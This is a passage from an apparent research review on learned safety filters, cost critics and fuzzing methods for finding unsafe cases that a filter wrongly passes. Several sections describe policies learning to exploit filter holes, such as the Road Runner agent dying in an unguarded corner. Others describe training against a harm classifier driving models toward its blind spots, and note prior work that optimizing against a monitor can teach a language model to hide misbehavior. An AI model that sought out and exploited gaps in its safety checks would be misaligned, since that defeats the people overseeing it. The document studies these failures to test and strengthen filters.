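Harm fell for all four models, and the small loss of helpfulness in the largest was not statistically significant. But the experiment does not test the claim about the boundary, because it compares the tuned models with the same models before tuning, not with models tuned simply to pass the classifier. Harm might have fallen for a more ordinary reason, such as the models learning to refuse more often. When Ball and Haupt used only the classifier's score, without the reward model, the smallest model refused almost everything and its helpfulness fell to 1.40.

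Another variant rewarded answers with high danger scores on prompts that the classifier labeled unsafe, on the theory that the filter would catch blatant answers more easily. The number of blocked answers from the largest model rose from 33 to 305, but the harm score also rose, from 0.14 to 0.27, because the training had removed refusals and the filter missed some of the harmful answers that replaced them.

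Ball and Haupt acknowledge that Boundary Guidance relies on the classifier being more accurate far from its boundary than near it. The method doesn't protect against regions where the classifier is confidently wrong. An unsafe answer that scores 0.01 gets a higher reward than an equally useful answer that scores 0.4, so training would push the model toward those regions. Ball and Haupt also cite earlier work suggesting that optimizing too much against a monitor can teach a language model to hide its misbehavior.

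### Critics that underestimate danger

Safety critics often keep learning while the policy trains, so their errors can develop in response to the policy's choices. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) studied this in cost critics, which estimate the total future cost of an action, such as the number of contacts with hazards. Training uses these estimates to keep the policy's average cost below a limit, so the critic shapes the policy without blocking individual actions.

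The problem is another form of the winner's curse, because a policy trying to reduce its cost favors actions whose estimates are low by mistake. If Q(s′, a′) is the true cost of action a′ in the next state and ε is a random error that averages zero, then

E[min over a′ of (Q(s′, a′) + ε)] ≤ min over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

Suppose ten actions all have a true cost of 10, and the critic's errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The lowest of the ten estimates averages about 8.5. If the limit is 9, then 82% of the time at least one action appears to be within it, although none is. Choosing the lowest estimate introduces this bias even though the critic's estimate for each action is unbiased.

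Gao and colleagues compared the cost estimates of two standard algorithms with the average cost of 1,000 episodes under the current policy. The estimates were consistently too low in several environments, so actions with high reward and excessive cost looked safe, and the policy chose them. The error also spread to earlier states, because the critic computes the cost of each state partly from its estimate for the next state.

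The fix stores unsafe states that the policy has visited and adds an extra cost to states that resemble them. The bias moved close to zero, and the policy stayed within its cost limit throughout training in four simulated running tasks with a speed limit. Adding the same constant everywhere was less effective, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3.

A critic that misses a danger completely is harder to correct. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives an example with two actions, for a policy that trains on the predictions of a learned model. The safe action has a reward of 0 and a cost of 0, and the unsafe action has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. The model's training data did not include the unsafe event, so it predicts a cost of 0 for both. Training maximizes

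predicted reward − β · predicted cost

and increases β whenever the real cost is over the limit. The unsafe action scores 1 − β · 0, which is 1 however large β becomes, so the policy keeps choosing it. If the model had predicted a cost of even 0.01, the safe action would have won once β passed 100. Developers can watch the violations happen in this example, but a stronger penalty cannot stop them until the model learns to predict the cost.

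### Zero violations, and the premise behind them

Oh and colleagues prove that search pressure does no harm when the filter is perfect, because there are no holes for the policy to find.

The experiments used Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated tasks. A small car had to reach a goal among pillars or drive fast around a circle, without hitting the pillars or crossing the surrounding walls. Both filters used a learned critic and a learned fallback policy. One used the critic's score to decide when to intervene. The other simulated the proposed action followed by the fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the simulated car reached a state known to be safe, such as a complete stop.

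The filter that ran simulations had zero violations on both tasks in all five runs. The filter that relied on the critic had some, which Oh and colleagues attribute to the neural network's approximation error. Two standard methods without a filter had more violations, and they earned no more reward than the policies trained behind either filter. The simulation filter's results therefore support checking actions in an accurate simulator, with a known safe state to aim for, but they don't show that a learned score is enough.

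These runs were short, with comparisons at 100,000 steps on one task and 150,000 on the other. The first Road Runner Blocker also appeared to work for far longer than that, although steps in different tasks are not equivalent. Collisions earn no reward in either car task, so training put little pressure on the policy to find unsafe actions that the filter missed.

Learned filters most seriously break the premise that the filter always returns a safe action. A filter can break it by passing an unsafe proposal or by replacing a proposal with an action that fails. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) tested the replacements by starting a robot in 250 states from which an exact controller could guarantee safety. A fallback policy that worked from images kept the robot safe in 240 of them, and one with direct access to the robot's true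 state did so in 246.

Learned filters also violate the assumption that safe actions go through unchanged. In the same work, the filter's world model, a network that predicts what will happen next, had not learned that the robot could turn right, so the filter classified states as unsafe if avoiding a collision required a right turn. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) describes a more general cause. These filters work on a latent, a compressed description of the robot's observations. If a safe state and an unsafe one have the same latent, the filter cannot distinguish them, so it either blocks a safe action or passes an unsafe one.

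In unfamiliar situations, learned filters tend to make the more dangerous error of judging an unsafe state to be safe. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) shows a world model predicting that a robot near failure would jump to a safe state, because the situation was unlike the model's training data. The filter then classified the situation as safe. *When World Models Lie* (2026) notes that such overly optimistic predictions delay the filter's intervention until it may be too late.

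Oh and colleagues' convergence result does not depend on the filter being safe, which is a problem when the filter has a hole. A fixed filter with a hole still gives the policy an environment with unchanging rules and bounded rewards, so a learning algorithm that converges in such environments will also converge here, to the best policy that the filter allows. In the earlier example of the robot and the forbidden shortcut, that policy takes the variant of the shortcut that the filter does not block.

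A filter that keeps learning violates the assumption that the rules stay fixed, which may be an advantage. Ju and colleagues update their robot's safety critic throughout training. A fall ends the run and produces an unsafe label, so a policy that starts exploiting an error in the critic also generates the data needed to correct it. By contrast, the Road Runner Blocker had stopped learning by the time the policy found the corner. Ju and colleagues also train the policy to propose actions close to the ones the filter would substitute, so the policy should test the filter less often.

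In simulation, their robot coped better with shoves and noisy actions than robots with no filter or a more short-sighted learned filter. A critic that looked 25 steps ahead, or half a second, worked best, while one that looked 50 steps ahead tended to be too cautious. They did not test whether the policy had learned to exploit the critic. Their design could help it do so because, all else equal, the filter makes a smaller correction when its several critics disagree, and they disagree more in unfamiliar states. The filter partly compensates by giving extra weight to the most pessimistic critics.

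### Robots that compete behind a filter

In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained four-legged robots to play a touchdown game. In the symmetric version, two robots start at opposite ends of a 5.2-by-3-meter field, and each tries to reach the other's line first. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. Wu and colleagues first trained a filter against a simulated opponent that tried to force failures, then trained the playing policy behind that filter.

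The goal was a "minimally exploitable" policy, which here refers to exploitation by an opponent rather than by the policy itself. The measure was the net win rate of the strongest opponent in the pool (its wins minus its losses, as a share of all games). This was 0.11 against the resulting policy and between 0.54 and 0.75 against eight alternatives. The resulting policy won 76.5% of its games and avoided safety violations in 90.0%. In a version with an attacker and a defender, the real robot played against a human and succeeded in seven of ten trials in each role. It stayed safe in eight trials as attacker and nine as defender.

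Four of the alternatives had trained without the filter and received it only for the evaluation. Adding it raised their safe rates by up to 22.4 percentage points but changed their win rates by at most 7.4, and they remained far behind the policy trained behind the filter. They kept proposing unsafe actions, and the filter's frequent interventions disrupted their play. This is a good reason to train a policy behind its filter, even though doing so puts the filter under search pressure.

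The same comparison gives a rough test of whether training taught the policy to exploit the filter's holes. If it had, the policy would probably have done worse than the four alternatives, which had no chance to learn about the holes. With the filter added, the alternatives avoided violations in 84.3% to 91.5% of games, compared with 90.0% for the policy trained behind it. In simulations of the attacker and defender game, the alternatives were safe in 69.1% to 76.6% of games and the policy trained behind the filter in 87.9%. The test is imperfect because the alternatives had learned about safety in different ways, for example through penalties.

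Wu and colleagues prove that perfect filters lead to policies that no safe opponent can exploit, and leave imperfect filters as an open question. Their own filter was imperfect, with violations in 10% of games, but the policy had no reason to seek out unsafe actions the filter missed, because a violation loses the game. In Road Runner, by contrast, dying earned points. A harder test for the robots would be a field where stepping out of bounds was the quickest way to score.

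## How a fuzzer searches for unsafe cases that a filter passes

Saunders and colleagues traced the Road Runner deaths to one corner of the screen only after the policy had learned to exploit it. A fuzzer might find such a weakness earlier because it can search for unsafe cases directly, instead of encountering them while optimizing for reward. But fuzzing comes from software testing, and a filter's mistakes are much harder to recognize than a program's crashes.

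### The loop in ordinary software

Suppose the program under test is an image viewer. The tester supplies a few valid image files, called seeds. The fuzzer picks one, makes a small random change (a mutation), such as flipping a few bits, and opens the result in the viewer. If the viewer crashes, the fuzzer saves the file for the developers. Otherwise, it checks which parts of the viewer's code ran. If the file reached new code, the fuzzer adds it to the seeds; if not, the fuzzer usually discards it. Then it picks another seed and repeats the process, often millions of times.

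Keeping the promising files lets small changes build on each other. A file that gets past the viewer's first validity check becomes the starting point for files that get past the second. Many fuzzers also give each seed an "energy", a weight that sets how often they pick it. No fuzzer can try every input to a realistic program, so fuzzers need rules of thumb for what to change next. *Deep Reinforcement Fuzzing* (2018) treats that choice as a reinforcement learning problem, and its learned fuzzer could outperform random changes.

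Software crashes are easy to detect because the operating system reports them. But a filter that passes an unsafe action keeps running normally and returns the same verdict it would for a safe action.

### The same loop around a policy and a filter

The fuzzer changes a test case, runs the policy and filter on it in a simulator, and checks the outcome. A test case can be a starting state, a scene, a sequence of events or actions, or a piece of text.

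*MDPFuzz* (Pang, Yuan and Wang, 2021) changes only the starting state. In the driving simulator CARLA, it shifts the positions and angles of 100 vehicles, and the policy then drives without further interference. It doesn't edit later states because a car that jumped sideways halfway through a run would be unrealistic, and so would any crash that followed.

*Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues, 2026) varies the timing of events in tests of small drones. Each test combines a stage of flight, an operator command, and a delay. When the operator switched to a manual mode during takeoff, every run failed with a delay under one second, 65% failed at one to five seconds, and none failed at five to ten. The failures at one to five seconds all occurred while the autopilot was still in one particular mode. These tests target conventional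 flight software, but a filter could have a similar flaw that appears only when an action arrives at the wrong moment.

For text, *EMBERS* (2026) starts from questions that an AI research system answered correctly and alters them in ways that resemble known weaknesses. It also keeps some promising questions that did not cause a failure, so the search does not keep returning to the same few seeds.

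With a filter in place, the fuzzer also needs an oracle, meaning a check that is independent of the filter, to decide whether a passed case was in fact unsafe. A simple search for the most harmful case that the filter passes looks like this:

```
pool = a few cases that the filter passes
repeat until time runs out:
    x = a case picked from the pool
    y = x with a small random change
    if the filter blocks y:
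        discard y
    else:
        run y and ask the oracle for harm(y)
        if harm(y) is above the safety limit: save y as a hole
        if harm(y) > harm(x): add y to the pool
```

Suppose the filter checks a single number, the speed at which a robot arm proposes to move, from 0 to 10. The true harm equals the speed, and anything above 6 is unsafe. The filter blocks every speed above 6 except those between 7.2 and 7.4, which it passes by mistake. Each mutation adds a random number between −2 and 2. A lucky search might go as follows:

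| Speed picked | Changed to | Filter | Harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 5.1 | passes | 5.1 | add to pool |
| 5.1 | 6.6 | blocks | not run | discard |
| 5.1 | 4.4 | passes | 4.4 | discard |
| 5.1 | 5.8 | passes | 5.8 | add to pool |
| 5.8 | 7.3 | passes | 7.3 | save as a hole |

Following the harm score helped the fuzzer reach the hole. It could not have got there directly from a speed of 4.0, because no mutation is larger than 2. From 5.8, each mutation has a 5% chance of landing in the hole, compared with 2% for a speed picked at random from the whole range.

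If the hole were between 9.0 and 9.2 instead, this search would never find it. Every other speed that the filter passes is 6 or lower, and a mutation can add at most 2, so the search could get no further than 8. Random picking would still have a 2% chance on every try. Larger mutations would fix the problem, and so would keeping some blocked speeds in the pool to mutate further.

### Who decides that a passed case was unsafe

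A hole is an unsafe case that the filter passes, so a fuzzer that relied on the filter to identify unsafe cases would never find one. It needs a reliable, independent way to tell whether a case is unsafe, and the difficulty of finding one is known as the oracle problem.

In a simulator, the oracle can often be a simple check for a collision or a fall. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) has a better oracle for its main example, a control task whose exact set of safe states is known. It can therefore count both the states that a learned safety function wrongly labels safe and those it wrongly labels unsafe. Few real robots are simple enough for the exact set to be known.

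Pang and colleagues count only concrete failures, such as collisions, as errors. Testers of neural networks have often also used inconsistency as a sign of error, for example when a slightly altered image gets a different label. Pang and colleagues argue that this doesn't work for policies, because a policy can recover from an odd decision. When they forced a simulated car that was driving almost straight to turn sharply right for a moment, it soon returned to normal.

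Even a concrete outcome, such as a drone completing its planned route, can be misleading. The drone would normally pass the test, but if the operator tried to take control halfway through, completing the route means that the drone ignored the command. To handle such cases, Chambers and colleagues built a decision tree that labels each test as passed, failed or invalid. A test is invalid if it did not create the intended situation, for example because the command arrived too late. They found that building and refining the tree took a lot of time and expertise.

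For text, the oracle is usually a person or another model. A model trained on the same examples as the filter is likely to miss some of the same harmful answers, so the fuzzer won't report them. False reports also become more common as the search goes on, because a fuzzer that looks for the highest harm score tends to collect harmless answers that the oracle scores too high. The same winner's curse affects best-of-n sampling. Someone needs to check at least a sample of the reported cases without relying on the oracle.

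### A second policy as a check

A simulated crash is not evidence of a flaw in the policy if the crash was unavoidable, as when a car is speeding toward a curb one meter away. To screen out such cases, Kang and colleagues count a failure only if a second policy succeeds on the same case. The second policy is trained independently and chosen for its low failure rate.

The table gives their three environments, with each policy's failure rate on randomly generated cases.

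| Environment | What the fuzzer changes | What counts as a crash | Tested policy | Second policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar, a weak car in a valley | starting position | not reaching the top in 200 steps | 1.1% | 0% |
| BipedalWalker, a two-legged robot | 15 numbers, including the terrain | falling within 300 steps | 1.6% | 0% |
| CARLA, city driving | 63 numbers, such as vehicle positions | a collision, or not arriving in 200 steps | 7.2% | 2.5% |

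The check discards impossible cases, as intended, but it also discards cases that defeat both the tested policy and the second one but that a better policy could handle. In CARLA, if the tested policy fails wherever the second one does, the check removes about 35% of failures on random cases (2.5 of every 7.2). The share could be quite different for cases that a fuzzer has selected for difficulty, and Kang and colleagues do not report how many the check removed. The discarded cases may include some of the most important ones, since a weakness shared by two separately trained policies may well appear in a third.

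The check can let through bad cases too. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, note that other vehicles in CARLA choose their direction at random when they enter an intersection, and that testers cannot fully control this. The second policy may therefore succeed because it met easier traffic. They also count a car that stops and waits forever as a "crash" in both MountainCar and CARLA, although a safety filter might be right to make it wait.

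Applied to a filter, the check would show whether a safe action was available when the filter passed an unsafe one. If the second policy also fails from that state, failure may already have been unavoidable, in which case the filter's mistake was letting the system reach that state. Discarding the case would hide that mistake, so a tester could instead go back through the run to the last state from which the second policy succeeds and examine what the filter passed next.

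### How the fuzzers choose where to look

A neural network typically runs the same code on every input, so a fuzzer gets little guidance from checking whether an input reached new code. The five fuzzers that Kang and colleagues compare use different signals to decide which cases to develop.

MDPFuzz picks seeds by sensitivity, which is how much a small change to the starting state alters the total reward:

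sensitivity = |R(s) − R(s + Δ)| / ‖Δ‖

Here R(s) is the total reward of a run that starts in state s, and Δ is a small random change. If a change of size 0.1 lowers the total reward from 50 to 20, the sensitivity is 300. The fuzzer picks each seed with probability proportional to its sensitivity.

After mutating the seed and running the policy, MDPFuzz saves the case if the policy crashed. Otherwise, it adds the case to the pool if the total reward was lower than the original seed's, or if the run was unlike earlier ones. It measures the second condition with a probability density:

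p(s₀) · ∏ p(sₜ, sₜ₊₁) / p(sₜ)

A run's density is the density of its first state multiplied by the density of each next state given the one before. The fuzzer calculates it from two statistical models, one for single states and one for pairs of successive states. A low density means the run is unfamiliar. In one example from Pang and colleagues, a run had a density of 0.008, below the threshold of 0.01, so the fuzzer kept it and updated the models. The run's density then rose to 0.048, so similar runs no longer counted as new. The calculation takes a quarter of a second regardless of how many runs came before, whereas comparing a new run with 3,000 stored ones took 157 seconds.

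The original program differed slightly from this description. Mazouni and colleagues found that it capped each ratio in the product at 1. In one game, it also stored starting states in a way that let the simulator overwrite them, so the pool filled with finished games. When they rebuilt the method, it did better in most cases without the density rule, so Kang and colleagues use an updated version.

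CureFuzz, which He, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process*, measures novelty with two small neural networks. The first has random weights that never change. The second learns to predict the first one's output on the states that the fuzzer visits. It becomes accurate on familiar kinds of state and stays inaccurate on unfamiliar ones, so its average error over a run serves as a novelty score. The energy of a seed is

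e^(−αr) + e^(βi) + γd

where r is the total reward, i is the novelty score, and d is how far apart two runs end up if their starting states differ slightly. The constants α, β and γ set the weight of each part. With all three at 1, a seed with r = 2, i = 0.1 and d = 0.2 has an energy of 1.44. One with r = 0, i = 1 and d = 0.5 has an energy of 4.22, so CureFuzz picks it about three times as often.

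To save simulator time, SeqDivFuzz uses a neural network to compare a run's states with those of stored reference runs, and stops the run early if they are too similar. This makes sense if runs that begin similarly also end similarly. But the fuzzer could miss a filter failure that occurs only at the end of an ordinary-looking run, such as when the bird crosses the screen normally and then waits in the corner for the Coyote.

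Quality-diversity search, which Kang and colleagues call QDFuzz, divides behavior into categories and tries to find a strong case in each. Someone testing the robot arm could divide the speeds into ten bands and keep one case per band, whether or not the filter blocks it. The fuzzer would then have a seed close enough to 9.0 to reach the hole there. But someone has to choose the categories by hand, and a poor choice can group a hole with harmless cases.

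The last method, G-Model, generates new cases instead of mutating old ones. It uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn random noise into realistic examples. The developers first train it on normal runs, then adjust it to generate more cases that end in unfamiliar states. In a game where several agents must avoid each other, He et al. saw that the crashes G-Model found tended to start near the edges of the permitted area, while those from CureFuzz were more spread out.

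MDPFuzz and CureFuzz also treat low reward as a sign of danger. This is reasonable for a driving policy whose reward falls when it crashes, and Pang and colleagues say their method suits failures that bring low rewards. But low reward is a poor guide to the holes in a filter that a policy is most likely to exploit. In Road Runner, dying in the corner raised the score, so a fuzzer searching for low reward would tend to move away from those deaths. A search for exploitable holes should look for cases with both high harm and high reward.

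### Changing the situation or changing the actions

All five fuzzers test a fixed policy. They vary the situation the policy starts in, and He and colleagues state explicitly that the policy does not change during fuzzing. A policy that trains behind a filter does something different, because it searches over its own actions:

- fuzzing the environment: the policy is fixed, and the search is over starting states s₀
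- exploitation by training: the filter is fixed, and the search is over action sequences a₀, a₁, a₂, …

The second search can be very large. One system that Pang and colleagues tested was an aircraft collision-avoidance controller, which chooses one of five moves, such as "strong left", at each of 100 steps. That allows 5^100 possible sequences, or about 8 × 10^69. The fixed controller produces only one of them for each set of starting positions and speeds that the fuzzer chooses. Further training could shift the controller to many of the others, and a filter that handled the original sequence perfectly might fail on them.

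Varying the test environment can reveal a filter's weaknesses. Ghosh, Sow and Zhang (2026), in *Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters*, tested hand-designed filters on a simulated humanoid robot, with different numbers of obstacles and with noisy or delayed distance readings. With a filter based on a control barrier function, the robot spent 0 time steps in collision with 5 obstacles present, 35 with 15, and 106 with 30. With another filter, the counts were 0, 258 and 646. The study was small, used preset difficulty levels instead of a search, and did not train the robot's controller to look for actions that the filters would wrongly pass.

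Adding random errors to the actions is not enough either. Pang and colleagues ran a simulated car 1,000 times and forced its steering fully left or right in randomly chosen frames. The car never crashed with 1% of the frames changed, and crashed in only 11.5% of runs even with half of them changed, because the policy kept correcting the errors. A policy that gained from a crash would not correct them, and could learn a series of actions that together caused one.

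Searching over actions also keeps runs realistic, because the simulator computes what follows each changed action. Pang and colleagues left later states alone because changing them directly could make a run unrealistic.

For a language model, a fuzzer can search over the environment by changing the user's prompt, or over actions by changing the model's answer. A filter could do well against thousands of altered prompts because the current model refuses most of them. That result would be weak evidence of how the filter would handle answers the model might learn to give after more training.

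Adaptive stress testing already has most of what a search over actions needs. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes it as a method that uses reinforcement learning to train an adversary, which chooses a disturbance at each step to find the most probable ways for a system to fail. An earlier team used it to look for likely mid-air collisions involving a prototype aircraft system. The adversary controls the system's surroundings. If it instead controlled the actions proposed to the filter, it would search for unsafe actions that the filter passes, much as a policy does.

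### Training a stand-in policy

Such an adversary would be a stand-in policy that developers train behind the filter in simulation to see which unsafe actions it learns to get past the filter. Giving it the same reward as the real policy should reveal the holes that normal training is likely to find. Rewarding it for harm instead should also reveal holes that bring no reward now but might in a later task. In either case, finding no holes is reassuring only if the stand-in explores about as well as the real policy will.

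Several robotics projects include parts of this test. In *FAITH* (2026), a policy trains with a learned filter between it and the robot. Its reward measures only the task, so an unsafe action that passes the filter lowers the policy's reward only if it also hurts task performance. This is close to the version of the test with the normal reward, but the filter also keeps learning between the policy's updates, so it may start blocking an unsafe action before the policy learns to rely on it.

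*RECREG* (2026) warns that if the filter wrongly passes unsafe actions early in training, the policy may get stuck proposing unsafe actions with high reward. RECREG therefore changes how the policy learns the value of its actions, so that safety counts as well as reward.

Wu and colleagues trained their touchdown robots' filter against an opponent that searched hard for failures, but only over the robot's surroundings. During that stage the robot was trying to stay safe rather than score, so the opponent had little chance to expose the risks a robot would take when trying to score.

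*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a learned filter before training the main policy. It measures how long the filter can keep simulated runs safe, then starts new runs near the failures, in states where the filter could still have prevented them. It gives extra weight to failures in regions of high task reward. The stated reason is that an overcautious filter would do the most damage there, but a policy is also most likely to search those regions for unsafe cases that the filter passes.

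None of these four methods rewards a policy for getting harmful actions past the filter. The closest is the Pong test that used a policy Saunders and colleagues had first rewarded for entering the forbidden area. A harder test would keep giving that reward while the policy trains with the Blocker in place, so that training reinforces any way of getting past it.

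## How many faults fuzzing finds and how fast the rate falls

Most measurements of how quickly fuzzing finds faults come from policies and ordinary software, not from safety filters. In both, fuzzers find the common faults quickly, and after that each new fault tends to take much more testing to find than the last.

### Twelve hours with six methods

Kang and colleagues ran five fuzzers and plain random testing for 12 hours each on three policies, and repeated every run five times. The table shows the averages for the two harder environments, the two-legged walking robot and the CARLA driving simulator. The percentages are crashes per test.

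| Method | Walker: tests | Walker: unique crashes | CARLA: tests | CARLA: unique crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 444,764 | 8,026 (1.81%) | 2,377 | 157 (6.61%) |
| MDPFuzz | 359,301 | 11,945 (3.32%) | 1,909 | 291 (15.19%) |
| QDFuzz | 131,919 | 7,330 (5.56%) | 2,175 | 195 (9.02%) |
| G-Model | 100,906 | 1,050 (1.04%) | 2,380 | 188 (7.92%) |
| CureFuzz | 87,379 | 1,000 (1.14%) | 2,217 | 140 (6.33%) |
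| SeqDivFuzz | 7,413 | 97 (1.32%) | 2,067 | 77 (3.81%) |

MDPFuzz found the most crashes in all three environments. On MountainCar, the easiest, it found only 2% more than random testing (5,861 against 5,731). Random testing came second there and on the walker, ahead of four methods designed to improve on it.

Random testing did well because it is fast. On the walker, it ran about ten tests a second. QDFuzz caused crashes three times as often per test, but it had time for only 30% as many tests, so it caused fewer crashes in total. CureFuzz and G-Model also spent time on the neural networks they train, and SeqDivFuzz spent so much time comparing runs that it completed fewer than 8,000 tests.

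In CARLA, each test takes about 18 seconds whichever method chooses it, so choosing good cases matters more. MDPFuzz found 85% more crashes there than random testing, but the standard deviation across its five runs was 55% of the average, compared with 4.5% for random testing. The gap between the two averages is a little under two standard errors, so the true advantage could be much smaller or larger. Testing a filter would probably resemble testing in CARLA if each case needs a realistic simulator, or a large language model to judge whether the output was harmful.

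All of these are crashes of policies running without a safety filter. The policies were also fairly easy to crash, even though Kang and colleagues had chosen them for their low failure rates.

### What counts as a unique crash

Kang and colleagues count two crashes as different if they have different starting states or different trajectories. They reason that a car may hit the same obstacle from two slightly different positions because of two different flaws, such as misjudgment in one case and a slow response in the other. But the rule also counts a single flaw many times, because a tiny change to the starting state makes a crash count as new.

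The uniqueness check seems to discard almost no crashes as repeats. The walking policy fails on about 1.6% of random cases, and 1.81% of the random tests ended in a "unique" crash. On MountainCar, the fuzzers vary only the starting position, so MDPFuzz's 5,861 crashes could all fall within a few short ranges of starting positions.

Counting this way also hides any decline in how fast a fuzzer finds new kinds of fault. Kang and colleagues report the area under each method's curve of total crashes against time. If a method finds crashes at a constant rate for 12 hours, this area is six times the final count. For random testing on the walker, that would be about 48,200, close to the reported 48,440. For MDPFuzz, it would be 71,700, and the reported area is 77,800, so MDPFuzz slowed down only slightly. A fuzzer that has found nearly 12,000 crashes and is still finding them almost as fast as at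 the start is probably hitting the same weaknesses repeatedly.

CureFuzz started each of its five runs on the walker with 1,000 seeds and found exactly 1,000 crashes every time, which suggests that it drops a seed after one crash. Kang and colleagues note that CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz discard seeds so aggressively that they often stop early. Their curves may therefore flatten because they have discarded their seeds rather than because few faults remain.

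Different fuzzers also caused crashes from almost entirely different starting states. Kang and colleagues conclude that the fuzzers explore different regions, and suggest combining a fast one, such as MDPFuzz, with one that seeks variety, such as QDFuzz. This is plausible because the two choose their cases differently, but a starting state for the walker consists of 15 numbers, so two fuzzers would almost never produce exactly the same one even if they had found the same weakness.

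Another of their results suggests that the crashes have a lot in common. They trained classifiers to recognize crashes from the 25 steps before the walker fell. A classifier trained on one fuzzer's crashes was at least 93% accurate when tested with any other fuzzer's. (Falls may look alike in their last moments whatever caused them, so this doesn't settle the matter either.)

### A million sessions on ordinary software

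The decline is clearer in ordinary software, because developers fix the bugs that fuzzing finds and the fuzzing service filters out duplicates. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025) covers about 1.12 million sessions in 878 projects on OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that repeatedly fuzzes open-source projects. A session typically lasts about ten minutes, and most projects have one a day.

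For each session number i, they calculated

Rᵢ = projects in which session i found a bug / projects that reached session i

Fuzzing found bugs in 36% of first sessions and 20% of second sessions. The rate first fell below 5% in the 26th session, at 4.90%, and then stayed near a median of 2.19% for more than 2,000 sessions. At that rate, fuzzing a project once a day would find bugs in about eight sessions a year.

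Most of the early bugs were already in the code when the projects joined OSS-Fuzz. The later ones are harder to interpret because the developers kept changing the code. Shirai and colleagues cite an earlier study in which recent changes had introduced 77% of the bugs that fuzzing found. The 2.19% therefore includes both old bugs that took years to find and new ones that may have been only days old. It could be much lower for a program that never changed.

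A filter could resemble either kind of program. If its developers don't change it after deployment, it gains no new holes, and the discovery rate could keep falling. If they retrain it every month, each version may have new holes, and earlier test results are a less reliable guide to it.

Bugs are found less steadily in any one project than averages over hundreds of projects suggest. Ding and Le Goues (2021), in *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs*, examined 23,907 bugs in 316 projects and often found slow periods interrupted by sudden spikes. A month with few new bugs is therefore weak evidence that a project has few left.

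One bug can also hide others. OSS-Fuzz checked 16,211 of these bugs and found that 11% occurred so often that they kept the fuzzer from testing the code behind them. A large hole in a filter could similarly hide smaller holes elsewhere if a fuzzer that looks for the highest harm score keeps returning to the large one.

### Why each new fault costs more

New faults become more expensive to find even when the program stays the same. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, studied this with more than four years of processor time on almost 300 open-source programs. They propose two empirical laws:

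- Finding the same bugs in half the time takes twice as many machines.
- Finding more bugs in the same time takes exponentially more machines, so that each additional bug might require doubling their number.

By their calculation, 512 machines could find in under a minute the same bugs that one machine found in about six hours. But suppose 25,000 machines no longer find any bugs in a month, and 2.5 million machines then find five more critical ones. Once developers fix those five, an attacker with 250 million machines could expect to find at most five more in a month.

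Böhme and Falk estimated the results for these numbers of machines from records of ordinary fuzzing runs, dividing the times by the number of machines rather than running that many. This assumes that the machines share every discovery instantly and without overhead, so real machines would do worse.

The explanation is that faults vary enormously in size, where a fault's size is the probability that one random test reveals it. If fault i has probability pᵢ, the expected number of faults found in n tests is

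S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

Suppose a program has six faults, with probabilities of one in 100, one in 1,000, and so on down to one in 10 million. The table compares it with a program whose six faults all have a probability of one in 10,000.

| Random tests | Faults found, very unequal sizes | Faults found, equal sizes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| 100,000 | 3.7 | 6.0 |
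| 1,000,000 | 4.7 | 6.0 |
| 10,000,000 | 5.6 | 6.0 |

When faults are of unequal size, running ten times as many tests finds about one more fault. After n tests, the discovery rate is roughly 0.43/n faults per test, so it falls to a tenth each time the total number of tests grows tenfold. Ten machines run any given number of tests in a tenth of the time, so they can still repeat old discoveries quickly.

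The law fails when all faults are the same size, because most of them turn up between 1,000 and 100,000 tests and then none are left. Böhme and Falk say it also fails when only one fault remains. The chance of finding that fault rises almost in proportion to the number of tests until it reaches about 63%, as does the chance that best-of-n selects a hole.

Real programs seem closer to the unequal case. In a set of 25 programs with known vulnerabilities, the number of additional vulnerabilities rose almost linearly with each doubling of the number of machines, and the linear fit explained at least 97% of the variation. The study included no learned filters, but filter holes may vary just as much, from a whole category of unsafe actions to a single odd phrasing.

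The OSS-Fuzz figures can serve as a rough comparison. If the rate fell in proportion to 1/n, a first-session rate of 36% would drop to 18% in the second session and 1.4% in the 26th. The actual figures were 20% and 4.90%, and after that the rate almost stopped falling. New code is a likely reason. (The comparison is loose because Shirai and colleagues counted projects with at least one bug, not the number of bugs.)

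### A fuzzer that gained from running in parallel

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *UniFuzz*, report a result that they think "might threaten" the law. Their fuzzer, also called UltraFuzz, spreads the work over many processor cores and hands out seeds from a central queue. They compared it with AFL, a standard fuzzer, running on one core for the same total number of core-hours. Averaged over 12 programs, UltraFuzz reached 1.09 times as many paths through the code as AFL with 4 core-hours and 1.28 times as many with 128, although the time spent on coordination should have made it do slightly worse.

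Zhou and colleagues trace this to how AFL divides its effort. When a seed leads to a new path, AFL doubles the number of mutations it will try on that seed. Suppose two seeds lead to the same new path. If one core works through them in turn, only the first gets the extra mutations, because the path is no longer new when the second reaches it. If two cores work on them at the same time, both can get extra mutations. On one program, UniFuzz applied this doubling 1,501 times, compared with 544 times for single-core AFL.

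The gain seems real, but new discoveries still take a lot of computing. Zhou and colleagues call the speedup "super-linear" because many cores did better than one core with the same total computing time. More total computing time can still bring much smaller gains: on the encryption library boringssl, UniFuzz reached 1,100 paths with 4 core-hours and only 1,544 with 128, or about 1.4 times as many paths for 32 times the computing.

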